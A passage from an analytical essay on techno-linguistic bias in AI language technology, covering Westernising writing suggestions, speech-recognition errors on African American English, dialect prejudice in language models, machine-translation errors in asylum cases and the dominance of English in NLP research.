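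The suggestions had a clear Western slant. The model's first food suggestion was always pizza or sushi, and its first festival was always Christmas. With suggestions, Indians wrote more like Americans who had no suggestions. A program that guessed each writer's country from the text was right 90.6 per cent of the time without suggestions and 83.5 per cent with them. On the emails, which contained few cultural references, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 per cent, so the suggestions changed more than mentions of Indian foods and festivals. Grammar corrections did not explain the change either, since the suggestions did not significantly reduce the Indian writers' errors.

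Some of the content also differed. Indian participants who wrote alone about Diwali, a Hindu festival, often described the worship of the goddess Laxmi, while those with suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Three of the 36 Indians with suggestions chose sushi as their favourite food, but none of the 24 without did. Forty-four per cent of those with suggestions wrote about an Indian public figure, compared with 54 per cent of those without. These differences are too small to show that the suggestions changed people's choices.

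The random assignment makes this the strongest causal evidence on any kind of adaptation to current AI, but the measured change may overstate how much the writers themselves adapted. Over half of the Indian writers' text came from the model, so much of the new resemblance may be the model's own prose appearing in both groups' work. The experiment does not show that people would write differently after turning the suggestions off. American texts also became more alike and moved slightly towards the style of Indians who wrote without suggestions, although Indian texts moved further towards the American style.

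Agarwal and colleagues also report that Americans gained more from the tool, but this is true only per accepted suggestion. Both groups saved about a third of their time, with no significant difference between them. The evidence that Indians altered suggestions in more texts is also weak. The researchers repeatedly resampled their data and ran a significance test on the results, which makes even a small difference look certain with enough resampling. The two groups' figures are about four points apart, and each is uncertain by about that much.

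The experiment does not test techno-linguistic bias directly, because everyone wrote in English. GPT-4o could have handled both groups' English equally well, and the mismatch lay in its assumptions about food, festivals and style. A direct test would compare, for example, Hindi suggestions for people writing in Hindi with English suggestions for people writing in English.

The writers were not forced to accept the model's suggestions. They ignored about 88 per cent of the 12,015 they saw, and the model offered Indian examples once they typed some Indian context. The suggestions still had an effect, even though the writers could easily have avoided it, and they may not have noticed it. The word "forcing" leaves out changes that happen because accepting the default is convenient.

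AI suggestions widened the range of words Indian writers used, contrary to the usual worry that AI makes language less varied. Their type–token ratio, a measure of vocabulary range, was lower than Americans' without suggestions and rose to about the American level with them. Agarwal and colleagues see this as a loss of an Indian style, but some writers would welcome the wider vocabulary.

### Refusing or abandoning the tool

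Speakers can also resist a system that works badly instead of adapting to it. One student in the study in Curaçao and Aruba wrote to the chatbot in Papiamentu about hot dogs and cheese pastries, and it replied in Spanish. The student rejected the chatbot's choice of language, but did so in English, writing "Speak Papiamentu!"

Others do the task themselves. In the diary study by Mengesha and colleagues, 22 people explained their dissatisfaction with voice technology, and seven of them said they had ended up completing a task by hand. A woman from New York said she had to correct so much of her message that she might as well have typed it. Typing a text message takes a minute or two, so the pressure to adapt is mild. It is greater for someone who cannot see the screen or cannot type.

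People may give up on a system before they change their speech enough to suit it. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić cite research on people who stutter, some of whom abandoned voice interfaces because the systems cut them off or misheard them. Stuttering is not a language, so this is only a parallel to what speakers of poorly supported languages may do.

The evidence that people give up on AI because it works poorly in their language is indirect. Daepp and Slaughter cite an estimate that people in countries where low-resource languages predominate adopt AI at a rate 20 per cent lower than demographics, wealth and internet access would predict. Some of the people behind this gap may have tried a chatbot in their own language and stopped, but others may never have tried one. Low trust or a lack of local uses could also contribute.

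Most studies of adaptation miss people who stop using a technology because they recruit current users. Daepp and Slaughter left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, which suits a study of regular use but excludes people who tried the chatbot in Amharic, found it poor and did not return. The 2023 definition also leaves them out because it covers people who adapt while they use a technology. Under this definition, a Yoruba speaker who stops using a chatbot has not adapted, but may have lost more than one who switched to English. Following the same people from their first attempt would show how many adapt, how many persist in their own language and how many leave.

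## How it differs from bias within a language

Techno-linguistic bias originally meant a difference between languages, whereas a speech recogniser that mishears African American English works differently for two varieties of one language. People use "language bias" for both, and also for stereotypes about people that a system picks up from text, but the three problems need different remedies.

### Stereotypes, varieties and languages

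Stereotype bias concerns what a system concludes about people. De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, trained programs to guess people's occupations from short online biographies. In occupations dominated by men, such as surgery, the programs identified women less reliably than men, even after the researchers removed names and pronouns. All the biographies were in English, so this bias against women did not come from the programs working worse in one language than another.

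Researchers can detect bias within a language by changing one detail of a text. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) put different names into 211 short biographies and asked 19 models yes-or-no questions about each person. On average, the models labelled people with typically Black names as self-disciplined 6 percentage points less often than people with typically white names. Developers can correct such judgements in training or keep the model out of decisions about people, but more text would not help if it contained the same stereotypes.

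Few tests for social bias in language models exist outside English. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) surveyed 376 tests, each in a single language, and found none in Hausa or Javanese, two of the world's 35 most widely spoken languages. Stereotypes in those languages may therefore go unnoticed.

When a system is less accurate for some varieties of a language, it gets some people's words wrong more often. A system that is equally accurate for all varieties can still judge speakers unfairly. Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, discuss software that screens job applicants and learns from interviews with successful ones. This software could be equally accurate for every accent and still give lower scores to ways of speaking that employers have not usually rewarded.

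The usual remedy for unequal accuracy is to collect more recordings or text from the people the system serves badly. Markl and McNulty argue that the data should be balanced between groups, not just representative. If 5 per cent of customers speak a dialect, a representative collection gives it 5 per cent of the recordings, which may be too few for the system to learn from.

Unequal accuracy between languages sometimes has the same remedy, but some gaps need a redesign, as with the lexical databases built around English.

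### Why dialects are hard to place

The researchers who coined "techno-linguistic bias" focused on differences between languages in 2023, then included dialects and sociolects in both of their 2024 papers. This was partly a change of emphasis, because Bella and colleagues had already intended the definition in their 2023 preprint to cover vernaculars, the everyday speech of particular groups. In the conference paper, they write that the effects of the bias on these different groups of speakers cannot be told apart.

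There is a good case for including dialects in the definition, because the line between a language and a dialect is often political. Serbian and Croatian speakers understand each other easily, yet the two count as separate languages, while Moroccan and Iraqi Arabic usually count as dialects of one language even though their speakers can struggle to understand each other. If the definition excluded dialects, the same gap in accuracy could count as techno-linguistic bias or not depending on whether people call the two varieties languages or dialects.

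But including them blurs the distinction between design problems and data problems. Bella and colleagues give the example of English text collections that leave out the speech of African Americans. They call the resulting weakness language modelling bias, although by their own distinction missing text is a data problem.

The example fits better if the method of collecting text removes the dialect. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), filters disproportionately remove African American English from training collections, and it makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets. In *BERnaT*, Azurmendi, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues (2025) raised the same concern about quality filters and non-standard varieties, and built Basque collections that include social media and historical texts. Gathering more raw text would achieve little if the filter discarded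 it. The shortage then comes from a working method, which Helm and colleagues count as part of design.

### How accurately recognisers handle African American English

The best-known measurement of bias within a language comes from Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*. They ran 19.8 hours of interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, and matched the recordings by the speaker's age and gender. They then calculated the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

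The average error rate was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, or roughly one error in every three words compared with one in every five. Microsoft's system had the lowest rates, at 0.27 and 0.15, and Apple's had the highest, at 0.45 and 0.23. These averages understate the practical difference. If a transcript with errors in more than half its words is useless, the systems failed on 23 per cent of the recordings of Black speakers and 1.6 per cent of the recordings of white speakers.

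Error rates varied more with dialect than with race. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used few features of African American English, and their median error rate was 0.20, close to the 0.18 and 0.15 of the two white groups. In Princeville, North Carolina, where speakers used about four times as many of these features per word, the median was 0.38. All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the eastern United States, so region may explain part of the gap.

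Koenecke and colleagues also looked for the cause. The recognisers' vocabularies included nearly all the words that both groups used. The Black speakers' transcripts were easier on average for publicly available language models to predict, partly because those speakers used fewer different words. When Black and white speakers said the same short phrases, the error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers. The researchers concluded that the systems were worse at recognising Black speakers' pronunciation and rhythm, probably because they were trained on too few recordings of Black speakers.

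Grammar may also matter. Markl and McNulty cite a 2020 study in which Google's recogniser handled habitual "be" poorly. In this feature of African American English, "I be in my office" means that the speaker is usually there.

Larger systems have not solved the problem. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) cites a test by Metzger and colleagues of 16 speech recognisers released between 2021 and 2025, which found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents was not reliably shrinking. A shortage of data could still be the cause, since a much larger dataset may contain little speech in those accents.

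### Prejudice triggered by a dialect

A model can understand a dialect and still rate its speakers lower. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested 12 versions of language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on short texts in African American English and standard American English. For example, one version of a sentence began "I be so happy" and the other "I am so happy". Without mentioning race, the researchers measured which adjectives, jobs and verdicts the models rated as likely for the writer.

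In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases for African American English and 22.8 per cent for standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

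Larger models were better at predicting text in the dialect but more prejudiced against its speakers. Accuracy and prejudice therefore need separate tests, because improving one may leave the other unchanged or make it worse. Training on human feedback made the models' explicit statements about African Americans more positive but did not significantly change the associations the dialect triggered. The researchers also tested Appalachian English and text with random errors, and concluded that a general bias against non-standard writing could not explain the results.

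The models in that study are old, but in early 2026 Törnberg found the same pattern in 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The experiment used 35 pairs of texts with the same content, one in dialect and one in the standard variety. On average, the models called the dialect version professional 77 percentage points less often than the standard version, and called its writer educated 69 points less often. All 19 also rated the dialect writer as less employable, by 31 points on average. By contrast, typically Black names raised the employability rating by 3 points. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias that is easiest to check.

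The 77-point gap is probably the least informative of these figures. Calling a text unprofessional may describe a social convention, and Törnberg's texts had dialect features added from a list, perhaps more densely than people use them. The employability ratings are harder to excuse, because the content was identical. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that it is still unknown how far such ratings affect real decisions.

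Models also tend to replace the dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open-weight models on 17,479 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version. All six generally favoured standard English, even after text in the dialect. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", for example, five favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), ChatGPT's replies to every minority variety of English tested lost many of that variety's typical features.

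This does not mean that chatbots should always answer in the user's dialect. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites research in which Black users wanted to choose when a model does so. Models can also imitate a dialect badly. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compared the writing of three models with that of native speakers and found that the models repeated stereotypes about African Americans. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini on real conversations and found that recognising the dialect did not make the models good at using it.

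One remedy for prejudice against a dialect is to translate it into standard English before the model reads it. This removes the cue for prejudice, but also the writer's own way of speaking. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* instead adjusts the model's internal states towards the dialect as it runs. This method shifted the models towards matching the user's variety about twice as much as the best alternative did, and largely preserved their standard English.

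### Five test cases

The 2023 definition requires that a system be less accurate in some languages than in others, that the gap come from the system's design, and that speakers have to adapt. The table applies this definition to five cases and, like the 2024 papers, counts dialects as languages.

| Case | Accuracy gap between languages | Cause in the design | Speakers have to adapt | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
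| A recogniser mishears a dialect | Yes | Unclear | Some report it | Possible but unproven |
| A model rates a dialect's speakers lower | Not necessarily | Mainly stereotypes in the training text | Seldom, since others often use the model to judge them | No, this is stereotype bias |
| A translator defaults to male forms | Sometimes | Sometimes | Little evidence | Depends on how the gender is lost |
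| A chatbot is weaker in Yoruba than in English | Yes | Probably mostly a shortage of data | Plausible but untested | Possible but unproven |
| A service does not offer a language | Nothing to compare | Not applicable | Yes, if they use it at all | No, this is the digital language divide |

Many African American users in the study by Mengesha and colleagues said they changed how they talked to voice technology, so the doubt is mainly about whether its design causes the gap in performance. Training recognisers on equal amounts of speech in each dialect could settle this. The formal condition in the 2024 conference paper requires only a distinct difference in performance, which the 2020 scores already show.

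Once that condition includes the speech of social groups, it is unclear how finely those groups can be divided. Koenecke and colleagues found an error rate of 0.41 for Black men and 0.30 for Black women, and the men used more features of the dialect. The definition gives no rule for deciding whether men's speech is a sociolect of its own. If every such difference counts, techno-linguistic bias means any unequal error rate between groups, which Markl and McNulty already call "predictive bias".

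The 2024 journal paper by Helm and colleagues explicitly excludes stereotypes that come from training text. The case is less clear when the judgement has a right answer, as with labelling a tweet's mood, than when it has none, as with deciding whether the tweet's writer deserves prison. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, the models gave the dialect and standard versions of a tweet different mood labels in 15 to 53 per cent of pairs. When the two versions mean the same thing, at least one of those labels must be wrong. If the errors fall mostly on the dialect version, the prejudice has also produced an accuracy gap.

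When a female cousin in French becomes male in Italian because the translation passes through English, the bias is built in. Bella and colleagues call this a combination of linguistic and gender bias. "My friend is a doctor" is a different case, because English does not give the friend's sex and Italian requires *amico* (male) or *amica* (female). A program that always chooses the male form misrepresents women, whichever languages it translates between, and it could offer both forms instead.

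It is unclear whether the definition covers errors in translating the Hungarian pronoun *ő*, which means "he" or "she". If a translation program always writes "he", it will get more sentences about women wrong from Hungarian than from French, which has separate words for the two. This is an accuracy gap between languages, but it arises from a stereotype and from the Hungarian sentence not specifying the person's gender.

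**The Yoruba chatbot.** The gap is well established and appears in Anthropic's figures. *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found that African languages had the lowest average scores with every model it compared, and suggests that their small share of training text is part of the reason. If so, most of the gap comes from the shortage of data that the 2023 definition sets aside. The tokeniser or other parts of the design may also contribute.

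People who speak a language that a service does not offer must use another language or go without the service, so they face the greatest pressure to adapt. The definition still excludes them, because the service has no accuracy to measure in their language. Helm and colleagues say they focus on how technology represents languages, not on how its benefits are distributed.

The exclusion is hard to apply to general-purpose chatbots, which often answer in languages their developers never promised to support. If a chatbot replies in a small language with a few correct words and a lot of made-up text, one tester could call the language unsupported and another could call the chatbot biased. The formal definition has no threshold for how well a system must work before a language counts as supported.

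## The argument that the bias is an epistemic injustice

Helm and colleagues need a further argument to call techno-linguistic bias an injustice, because a tool can work unevenly without being unjust. They take it from the philosopher Miranda Fricker, whose 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice* describes ways of wronging people as knowers, for example by dismissing what they say because of who they are.

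### Fricker's two kinds of injustice

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a hearer to give a speaker too little credibility. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints about foul-smelling tap water after the city switched its supply to a polluted river. Researchers later found high levels of lead in the water.

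People suffer hermeneutical injustice when they cannot make an important experience understood because their society's shared concepts do not cover it and their group has had too little say in forming those concepts. Fricker's main example is Carmita Wood, an American woman who was sexually harassed at work in the late 1960s, before the term existed. The experience upset her, but she could not fully explain it, even to herself. A group of women discussed such experiences, named them "sexual harassment" and campaigned for others to adopt the term.

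Helm and colleagues treat Fricker's idea as a development of an earlier one by the literary theorist Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak. In 1988 Spivak argued that the "subaltern", which includes colonised people, lower castes and the working class, cannot speak, because elites presume to speak for them and control the means of resistance. Helm and colleagues call this process epistemic colonisation, in which one culture imposes its ways of knowing on another. But in Fricker's account shared concepts can be incomplete without anyone intending it, whereas in Spivak's, elites actively put themselves in other people's place.

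### The argument in steps

Helm and colleagues do not set out their argument formally, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. Languages mark distinctions that matter in their speakers' social lives.
2. Widely used language technology cannot express many of these distinctions.
3. Speakers depend on this technology to communicate.
4. They are therefore less able to make their lives understood.
5. This loss falls mainly on groups that already have less power.
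6. The technology therefore does them a hermeneutical injustice.

The 2024 journal version of their paper makes the fourth step conditional, so the argument is partly a prediction. If gaps caused by biased translation become a normal part of communication between languages, only some people will be able to express themselves fully.

The claim that technology "cannot" express the distinctions is true of lexical databases built around English meanings, but it is too strong for translation programs, which could usually express them with a paraphrase.

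### Whether a missing word hides an experience

Linguistic relativity is the view that the language people speak influences how they think. Few linguists now believe the strong form, that people cannot think what their language has no words for, but weaker forms have some support. In a 2007 experiment by Jonathan Winawer and colleagues, Russian and English speakers could both tell shades of blue apart. Russian has separate basic words for light and dark blue, and Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster when the colours had different names in Russian. English speakers showed no such advantage. The Russian speakers lost theirs when they had to repeat numbers silently during the task, which suggests that the words had helped.

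Helm and colleagues do not need the strong claim that people cannot grasp an idea without a word for it. That claim would undermine their proposals, because if it were true, even a better translator could not convey an idea to English speakers who had no word for it.

The argument depends on the missing word mattering, and many lexical gaps are unlike Carmita Wood's problem. The words "sexual" and "harassment" both existed, but people had not yet recognised the behaviour as one kind of wrong. English speakers have no single word for a mother's sister's elder daughter, but they are not confused about who she is and can describe her in a few words.

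Some gaps between languages take more work to bridge. In an interview with Kimberly Nevala for the podcast *Pondering AI*, Helm describes making a magazine with the Sateré-Mawé, an Amazonian people whose language has at most 10,000 speakers left, to connect their ways of preserving water with Western technology. The group had to discuss almost every term, because English and Portuguese had no words for many of the local tools and practices, and Sateré-Mawé had none for many Western ones. Helm concludes that translation means building cultural understanding. People can explain such ideas across languages, but they need time and someone to ask, which a program that receives one sentence and returns another doesn't have.

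Another example from Helm and colleagues is wrong. They write in the 2024 journal version that speakers of Swahili, Arabic and Amharic count time from sunrise and sunset, so that 7 a.m. shifts with the seasons, and argue that this way of knowing time does not translate one-to-one into English.

Swahili speakers count the hours from a fixed six o'clock, around dawn and dusk. *Saa moja asubuhi*, literally "hour one in the morning", is 7 a.m. all year round, and *saa saba mchana*, "hour seven in the daytime", is 1 p.m. Amharic speakers in Ethiopia use the same six-hour difference, while modern Arabic speakers generally use the same clock as English speakers. Sunrise changes little near the equator, and in Nairobi it varies by only about half an hour over the year.

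Swahili clock time therefore converts exactly into English. A program that translated *saa moja asubuhi* word for word would still move a 7 a.m. hospital appointment to 1 a.m. That error would be dangerous, but a simple rule would fix it without any loss of meaning.

### Who lacks the concept

Swahili speakers know the difference between raw and cooked rice, however a database treats their words for them. Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and The Preservation of Ignorance*, places cases like theirs on a scale. At one end is Carmita Wood, who could not fully understand her own experience. At the other is Joe, a character in Ian McEwan's novel *Enduring Love*, whose stalker wants to convert him to religion. Joe understands what is happening, and almost anyone he told would too, but the police form has no box for it.

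Some groups fall in between. Their members understand their experiences and can explain them to each other but not to outsiders. Fricker's example is the children of Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain. They thought of themselves as British citizens, while white Britons thought in terms of "accepting" or "rejecting" them.

A Tamil speaker describing family obligations to an English-speaking official might belong in this middle range. The rice example does not, because the Swahili and Japanese speakers both have the concept, and only the English-based database lacks it.

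Calling this a hermeneutical injustice requires counting the tool as part of the society's shared stock of concepts. Kay and colleagues do something similar with "generative hermeneutical ignorance", in which the gap comes from the limits of an AI model. They cite an image generator that gave Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors broad modern American smiles. Extending the concept to the tool is reasonable if two groups communicate mostly through it, but less so while they have other ways to reach each other.

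Two of Fricker's critics offer concepts that fit the bias better. In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, Pohlhaus (2012) describes "willful hermeneutical ignorance", in which marginalised people have already developed adequate concepts, but people in dominant positions don't use them and continue to misunderstand the world. Kristie Dotson calls a closely related wrong contributory injustice. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) summarises contributory injustice as dismissing marginalised people's interpretations or forcing them through dominant frameworks.

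Pohlhaus gives the example of employers who treat maternity leave as a kind of disability leave. They stretch an old category when they should rethink their idea of a worker. Designers who attach *mchele* (raw rice) to the English "rice" do much the same, so the databases are a better example of contributory injustice than of a missing concept.

Fricker replies that her original account already allowed for groups with well-developed concepts of their own. She also maintains that hermeneutical injustice is structural and has no individual perpetrator, although a hearer who resists new concepts out of self-interest is to blame for resisting them. The dispute is partly about what she meant by a "collective" resource. According to *Speak No Evil*, some critics took it to mean the only concepts available to anyone, including the marginalised group.

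The choice between these accounts affects who is to blame. "Willful" implies that someone could have used the missing concepts and did not, but Helm and colleagues describe the bias as mostly unintentional. Designers had a practical reason to use the English WordNet, since nothing else covered as many meanings. The charge is stronger if they keep using it after someone has shown them the fault and a workable alternative. Kay and colleagues suspect that powerful developers may fail to correct such faults even when they see the evidence, but do not test this.

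Dominik (2025), in *Interpretive injustice*, describes a kind of injustice that can occur even when no one lacks a concept. It includes misinterpretation, in which dominant groups attribute the wrong meaning to what others say. Mistranslation is similar, although a program makes the error and the dominant group only relies on it. *Theorizing "Linguistic" Hermeneutical Injustice as a Distinctive Kind of "Intercultural" Epistemic Injustice* proposes that languages themselves can suffer injustice. This claim is harder to defend because a language has no experiences for others to understand.

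### Dependence and the asylum cases

Many speakers of poorly served languages can avoid a bad tool by using another language. Most of the students in Curaçao and Aruba described earlier named English as their language for AI, and they did not need a chatbot in Papiamentu to get an answer. Switching takes effort, but being able to switch weakens the claim that speakers depend on technology in their first language.

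People depend most on machine translation when they speak only one language, nobody present shares it, no interpreter is available and they cannot check the translation. Asylum seekers can be in this position, and Helm and colleagues cite reports of translation errors in asylum cases as the most severe harm.

In 2023, Context, a news outlet of the Thomson Reuters Foundation, reported on a Brazilian man it called Carlos, who could not read or write and spoke only Portuguese. During six months in US immigration detention, he filled in his asylum papers with a tablet's voice recorder and a translation app. A translator who later helped him found that the names of his city and state were wrong and that sentences were reversed. She believes the first attempts to secure his release were rejected because of these errors.

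In another case, a US court denied asylum to a Pashto speaker from Afghanistan because her written application did not match her interviews. She had told interviewers that she went through an event alone, but the application seemed to mention other people. According to Deck, in *AI translation is jeopardizing Afghan asylum claims*, a crisis translator found that an automated tool had changed her "I" to "we".

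These cases show that a bad translation can do great harm, but they do not involve missing concepts. Pashto has separate words for "I" and "we", and every language can name a city. The errors may have come from a shortage of training text, a cause that the definition of techno-linguistic bias excludes. The cases support the claim that inaccurate tools make people harder to understand, but not that the tools lack the speakers' concepts.

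Testimonial injustice fits the Pashto case better, since the court disbelieved the woman. However, Fricker's definition requires prejudice, and a judge comparing two conflicting documents may have none. Kay and colleagues argue that when algorithms are involved, the injustice depends on people giving the algorithm too much credibility. That describes the case well, because the court trusted the translated document over the woman's own account.

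Nobody knows how common such errors are. Ariel Koren, who founded the volunteer network Respond Crisis Translation and used to work for Google Translate, told Context that one of the network's translators had found problems from machine translation in an estimated 40 per cent of his Afghan asylum cases. This is one person's estimate, and people may be more likely to turn to such a group when something has gone wrong. The group also has a stake, since its *AI Machine Translation Jeopardizing Afghan Asylum Claims* objects that the tools put translators out of work. In reply, Google told Context that it applied a high standard of testing to all 133 languages it then supported.

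The tools have improved since then, but they still need checking. Browning (2026) lists faulty AI translations among the risks that immigration lawyers create for clients when they do not vet the technology. Lee (2026), in *AA v SOSHD*, describes a British asylum appeal from October 2026 in which a witness used ChatGPT to translate a letter he had written in Arabic. The judge noticed because the letter ended with the chatbot's offer to adapt it into a formal affidavit. The witness explained that his daughter had compared the two versions, and the Home Office's representative did not argue that the use of AI reduced the letter's weight. The daughter's check had removed the main danger, but many applicants have no relative who can read both languages.

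Human interpreters make errors too. Shehadeh (2026) reports a practitioner's account of an applicant who told the same story at two hearings and seemed coherent at one and inconsistent at the other. Only the interpreter had changed, but in the official record the inconsistency appeared to be the applicant's. Shehadeh blames a system that chooses interpreters by cost and does not require accreditation. A fair test of the harm from translation software would therefore compare the software with the interpreters that applicants actually get.

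Government policy also creates some of the dependence. According to a thesis by Wright, the US government pays for interpreters for people in removal proceedings, but people who apply for asylum through an interview with the immigration service must bring their own. Those who cannot afford one may turn to an app, whatever its quality.

### Whether the loss follows existing power

Fricker calls a failure to be understood "incidental" if it is accidental and "systematic" if it belongs to a wider pattern of disadvantage. Joe's trouble with the police is incidental. Several of the best examples of techno-linguistic bias also look incidental, because the speakers affected all have a state that uses their language in schools, courts and government. A program that translates through English drops the sex of a cousin for French and Italian speakers, and Hungarian, Japanese and Korean speakers get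 the wrong word for "brother".

Khanna and Li provide evidence that languages strong offline but nearly absent online are systematically concentrated in Africa, South and Southeast Asia, and the Indigenous regions of the Americas. Even small European languages, by comparison, tend to have a solid digital presence. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers, but Icelandic, with about 320,000, is far better represented online for its size. Khanna and Li attribute the pattern to colonial hierarchies, although the geographic pattern alone does not separate the effects of colonial rule from those of present-day wealth.

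Their data measure how much material exists online, not how well a system handles a language. The best evidence of unequal power therefore concerns the shortage of data, while much of the clearest evidence of design faults comes from languages with powerful institutions behind them. The injustice argument requires unequal power and design faults to occur in the same language. They do in Swahili, where English-based databases merge the words for rice, and arguably in Tamil and Malayalam, where the same databases merge the detailed words for cousins. The argument therefore has much less evidence behind it than it implies.

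### The value of a common language

Adapting to English can also bring benefits. In the Nevala interview, Helm says the research is not a criticism of trade languages. Helm, a German who works in the Netherlands, teaches in English on a programme of 130 students from around the world, which would be impossible without a shared language. The 2023 preprint also acknowledges that the value of diversity has limits.

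A common language has drawbacks even without AI. *How to Fight Linguistic Injustice in Science* argues that a common language helps scientists share results, but that some of the ideas that come from working in many languages are lost and non-native speakers' insights get less attention. *Language as a Source of Epistemic Injustice in Organisations* (Wilmot, 2024) finds a similar problem in companies, where people judge a speaker's credibility partly by how well they speak the company's language.

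Translation tools could reduce these burdens, because a researcher could write in Hungarian and translate the result. Even a biased tool may leave this researcher better off than writing in English unaided.

The arrangement may still be unfair despite its benefits, since people who grow up speaking English gain from the common language without having to learn it. Small communities face a harder choice. Helm points out that if they join technical systems owned by Western companies, they give up some of the autonomy that Indigenous peoples fought for, but if they stay out, younger generations can lose access to the global economy. Only the community can weigh these losses, and it can do so only if staying out is a real option.

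### What each diagnosis implies

Helm and colleagues separate epistemic injustice from the unfair distribution of goods such as books and software. On the distributive view, Yoruba speakers can complain that they get a worse chatbot than English speakers do, while on the epistemic view their complaint is that its makers did not take them seriously as people with knowledge of their own.

Kay and colleagues make this distinction less clear. They describe "access injustice", in which speakers of some languages get worse or different information because developers gave those languages low priority. In an earlier test they cite, GPT-3.5 gave lower average death tolls for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants when asked in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language. They count access injustice as an epistemic injustice, but their remedy is to distribute high-quality AI more fairly.

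Under the distributive diagnosis, the remedies are more text, more recordings, cheaper access and better models in neglected languages. Khanna and Li recommend several such measures, including keyboards, spell-checkers and a duty on AI companies to report gaps between languages. Under the epistemic diagnosis, the remedies are to change the systems themselves, for example by building databases that accept meanings from any language, and to give speakers a say in the design. Helm sums this up by replacing Meta's slogan "no language left behind" with "no community left behind".

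The two diagnoses can conflict. Adding Swahili to a database built around English meanings is progress on the distributive view, but Helm and colleagues warn that such expansion can harm linguistic diversity. A crude Swahili entry helps someone who has no dictionary, but it harms speakers if a school or a court uses it in place of a good dictionary or an interpreter.

A community may also not want full inclusion. Fricker notes that oppressed groups sometimes benefit from keeping their ways of understanding the world to themselves. Her example is the writer Alice Walker, whose parents, in the segregated American South, taught their children to see white people's racism as a sign of stunted character and to work around it like the weather. Such a group could reasonably refuse to have its concepts recorded in a global database.

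Neither diagnosis is enough for the asylum cases, where the remedy lies mostly with the institutions that rely on the translations. They could provide qualified interpreters, read the translated statement back to the applicant before using it, and check the translation before treating an inconsistency as a lie. Applicants also need to know when software has handled their words. In October 2026, Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* reported that the British Home Office uses AI tools in every asylum decision, including one that summarises cases, without telling applicants. Its experts had checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries produced between April and July. Although these tools do not translate, applicants who do not know a summary exists cannot correct it.

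## How language technology is developed and who takes part

Helm and colleagues blame the bias on how researchers work, which is partly why they want speakers to have a say in the design of language technology. Bella and colleagues, who make this argument most fully, say that computational linguists publish in English and mostly study English, then apply methods developed for English to languages that nobody on the team can read. Mistakes that any speaker would notice therefore stay in the system. If this is right, a better algorithm alone will not end the bias, because the same research habits will produce new faults.

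### How much research is about English

In *Primum Non Nocere*, Schwartz (2022) searched for the names of languages in 9,602 abstracts from five conferences and two journals of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Of these, 7,995, or 83 per cent, named no language, and Schwartz assumes that essentially all of those papers are about English. The true share of papers about English could be lower, because some of them may concern mathematical methods or many languages at once, or higher, because other abstracts name English. Only two abstracts named an Indigenous language of Australia, and none named an Indigenous language of South America. Bella and colleagues cite the 83 per cent slightly differently, as the share of papers at the field's main conference between 2013 and 2021 that were explicitly or implicitly about English.

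A newer count, in *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026), used a language model to label 7,906 papers from the 2023 to 2025 review cycles. The model classed 78 per cent as English only, 16 per cent as multilingual and 4 per cent as studies of one other language, about half of them Chinese. The two counts' methods differ too much to treat the fall from 83 to 78 per cent as progress. Both counts also cover a shrinking part of the field. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026), the ACL's outlets published about 80 per cent of active researchers' papers until 2020 but only 63 per cent in 2025, as authors moved to general machine-learning conferences.

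Peer review may discourage work on other languages. Barkhordar and colleagues looked for comments that judged a paper by its choice of language rather than its merits. They found them in 14.8 per cent of reviews of papers on a single language other than English, and in 0.4 per cent of reviews of English papers. Some of these reviews gave undeserved praise, but more than twice as many were negative. The most common complaint was that a method should also work in other languages, even though the researchers had never claimed that it did. Most of the public reviews are of accepted papers, so the real penalty could be larger. Helm describes a similar incentive in the interview with Nevala, saying that young researchers build careers by beating benchmarks at top conferences and that a small language offers little chance of that.

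It is harder to say how many speakers of neglected languages take part in the research. The ACL's 2017 statistics, quoted in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'* (2026), put 55 per cent of researchers in the Americas and 23 per cent in Asia or Oceania. They give a single figure of 19 per cent for Europe, Africa and the Middle East, so they don't show Africa's share.

These counts do not prove that the focus on English makes technology worse in other languages. English also has the most text, and the equal-content experiments described earlier suggest that the amount of text explains much of the gap. Better evidence that the focus matters comes from errors that a reader of the language would have caught.

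### Errors that developers cannot see

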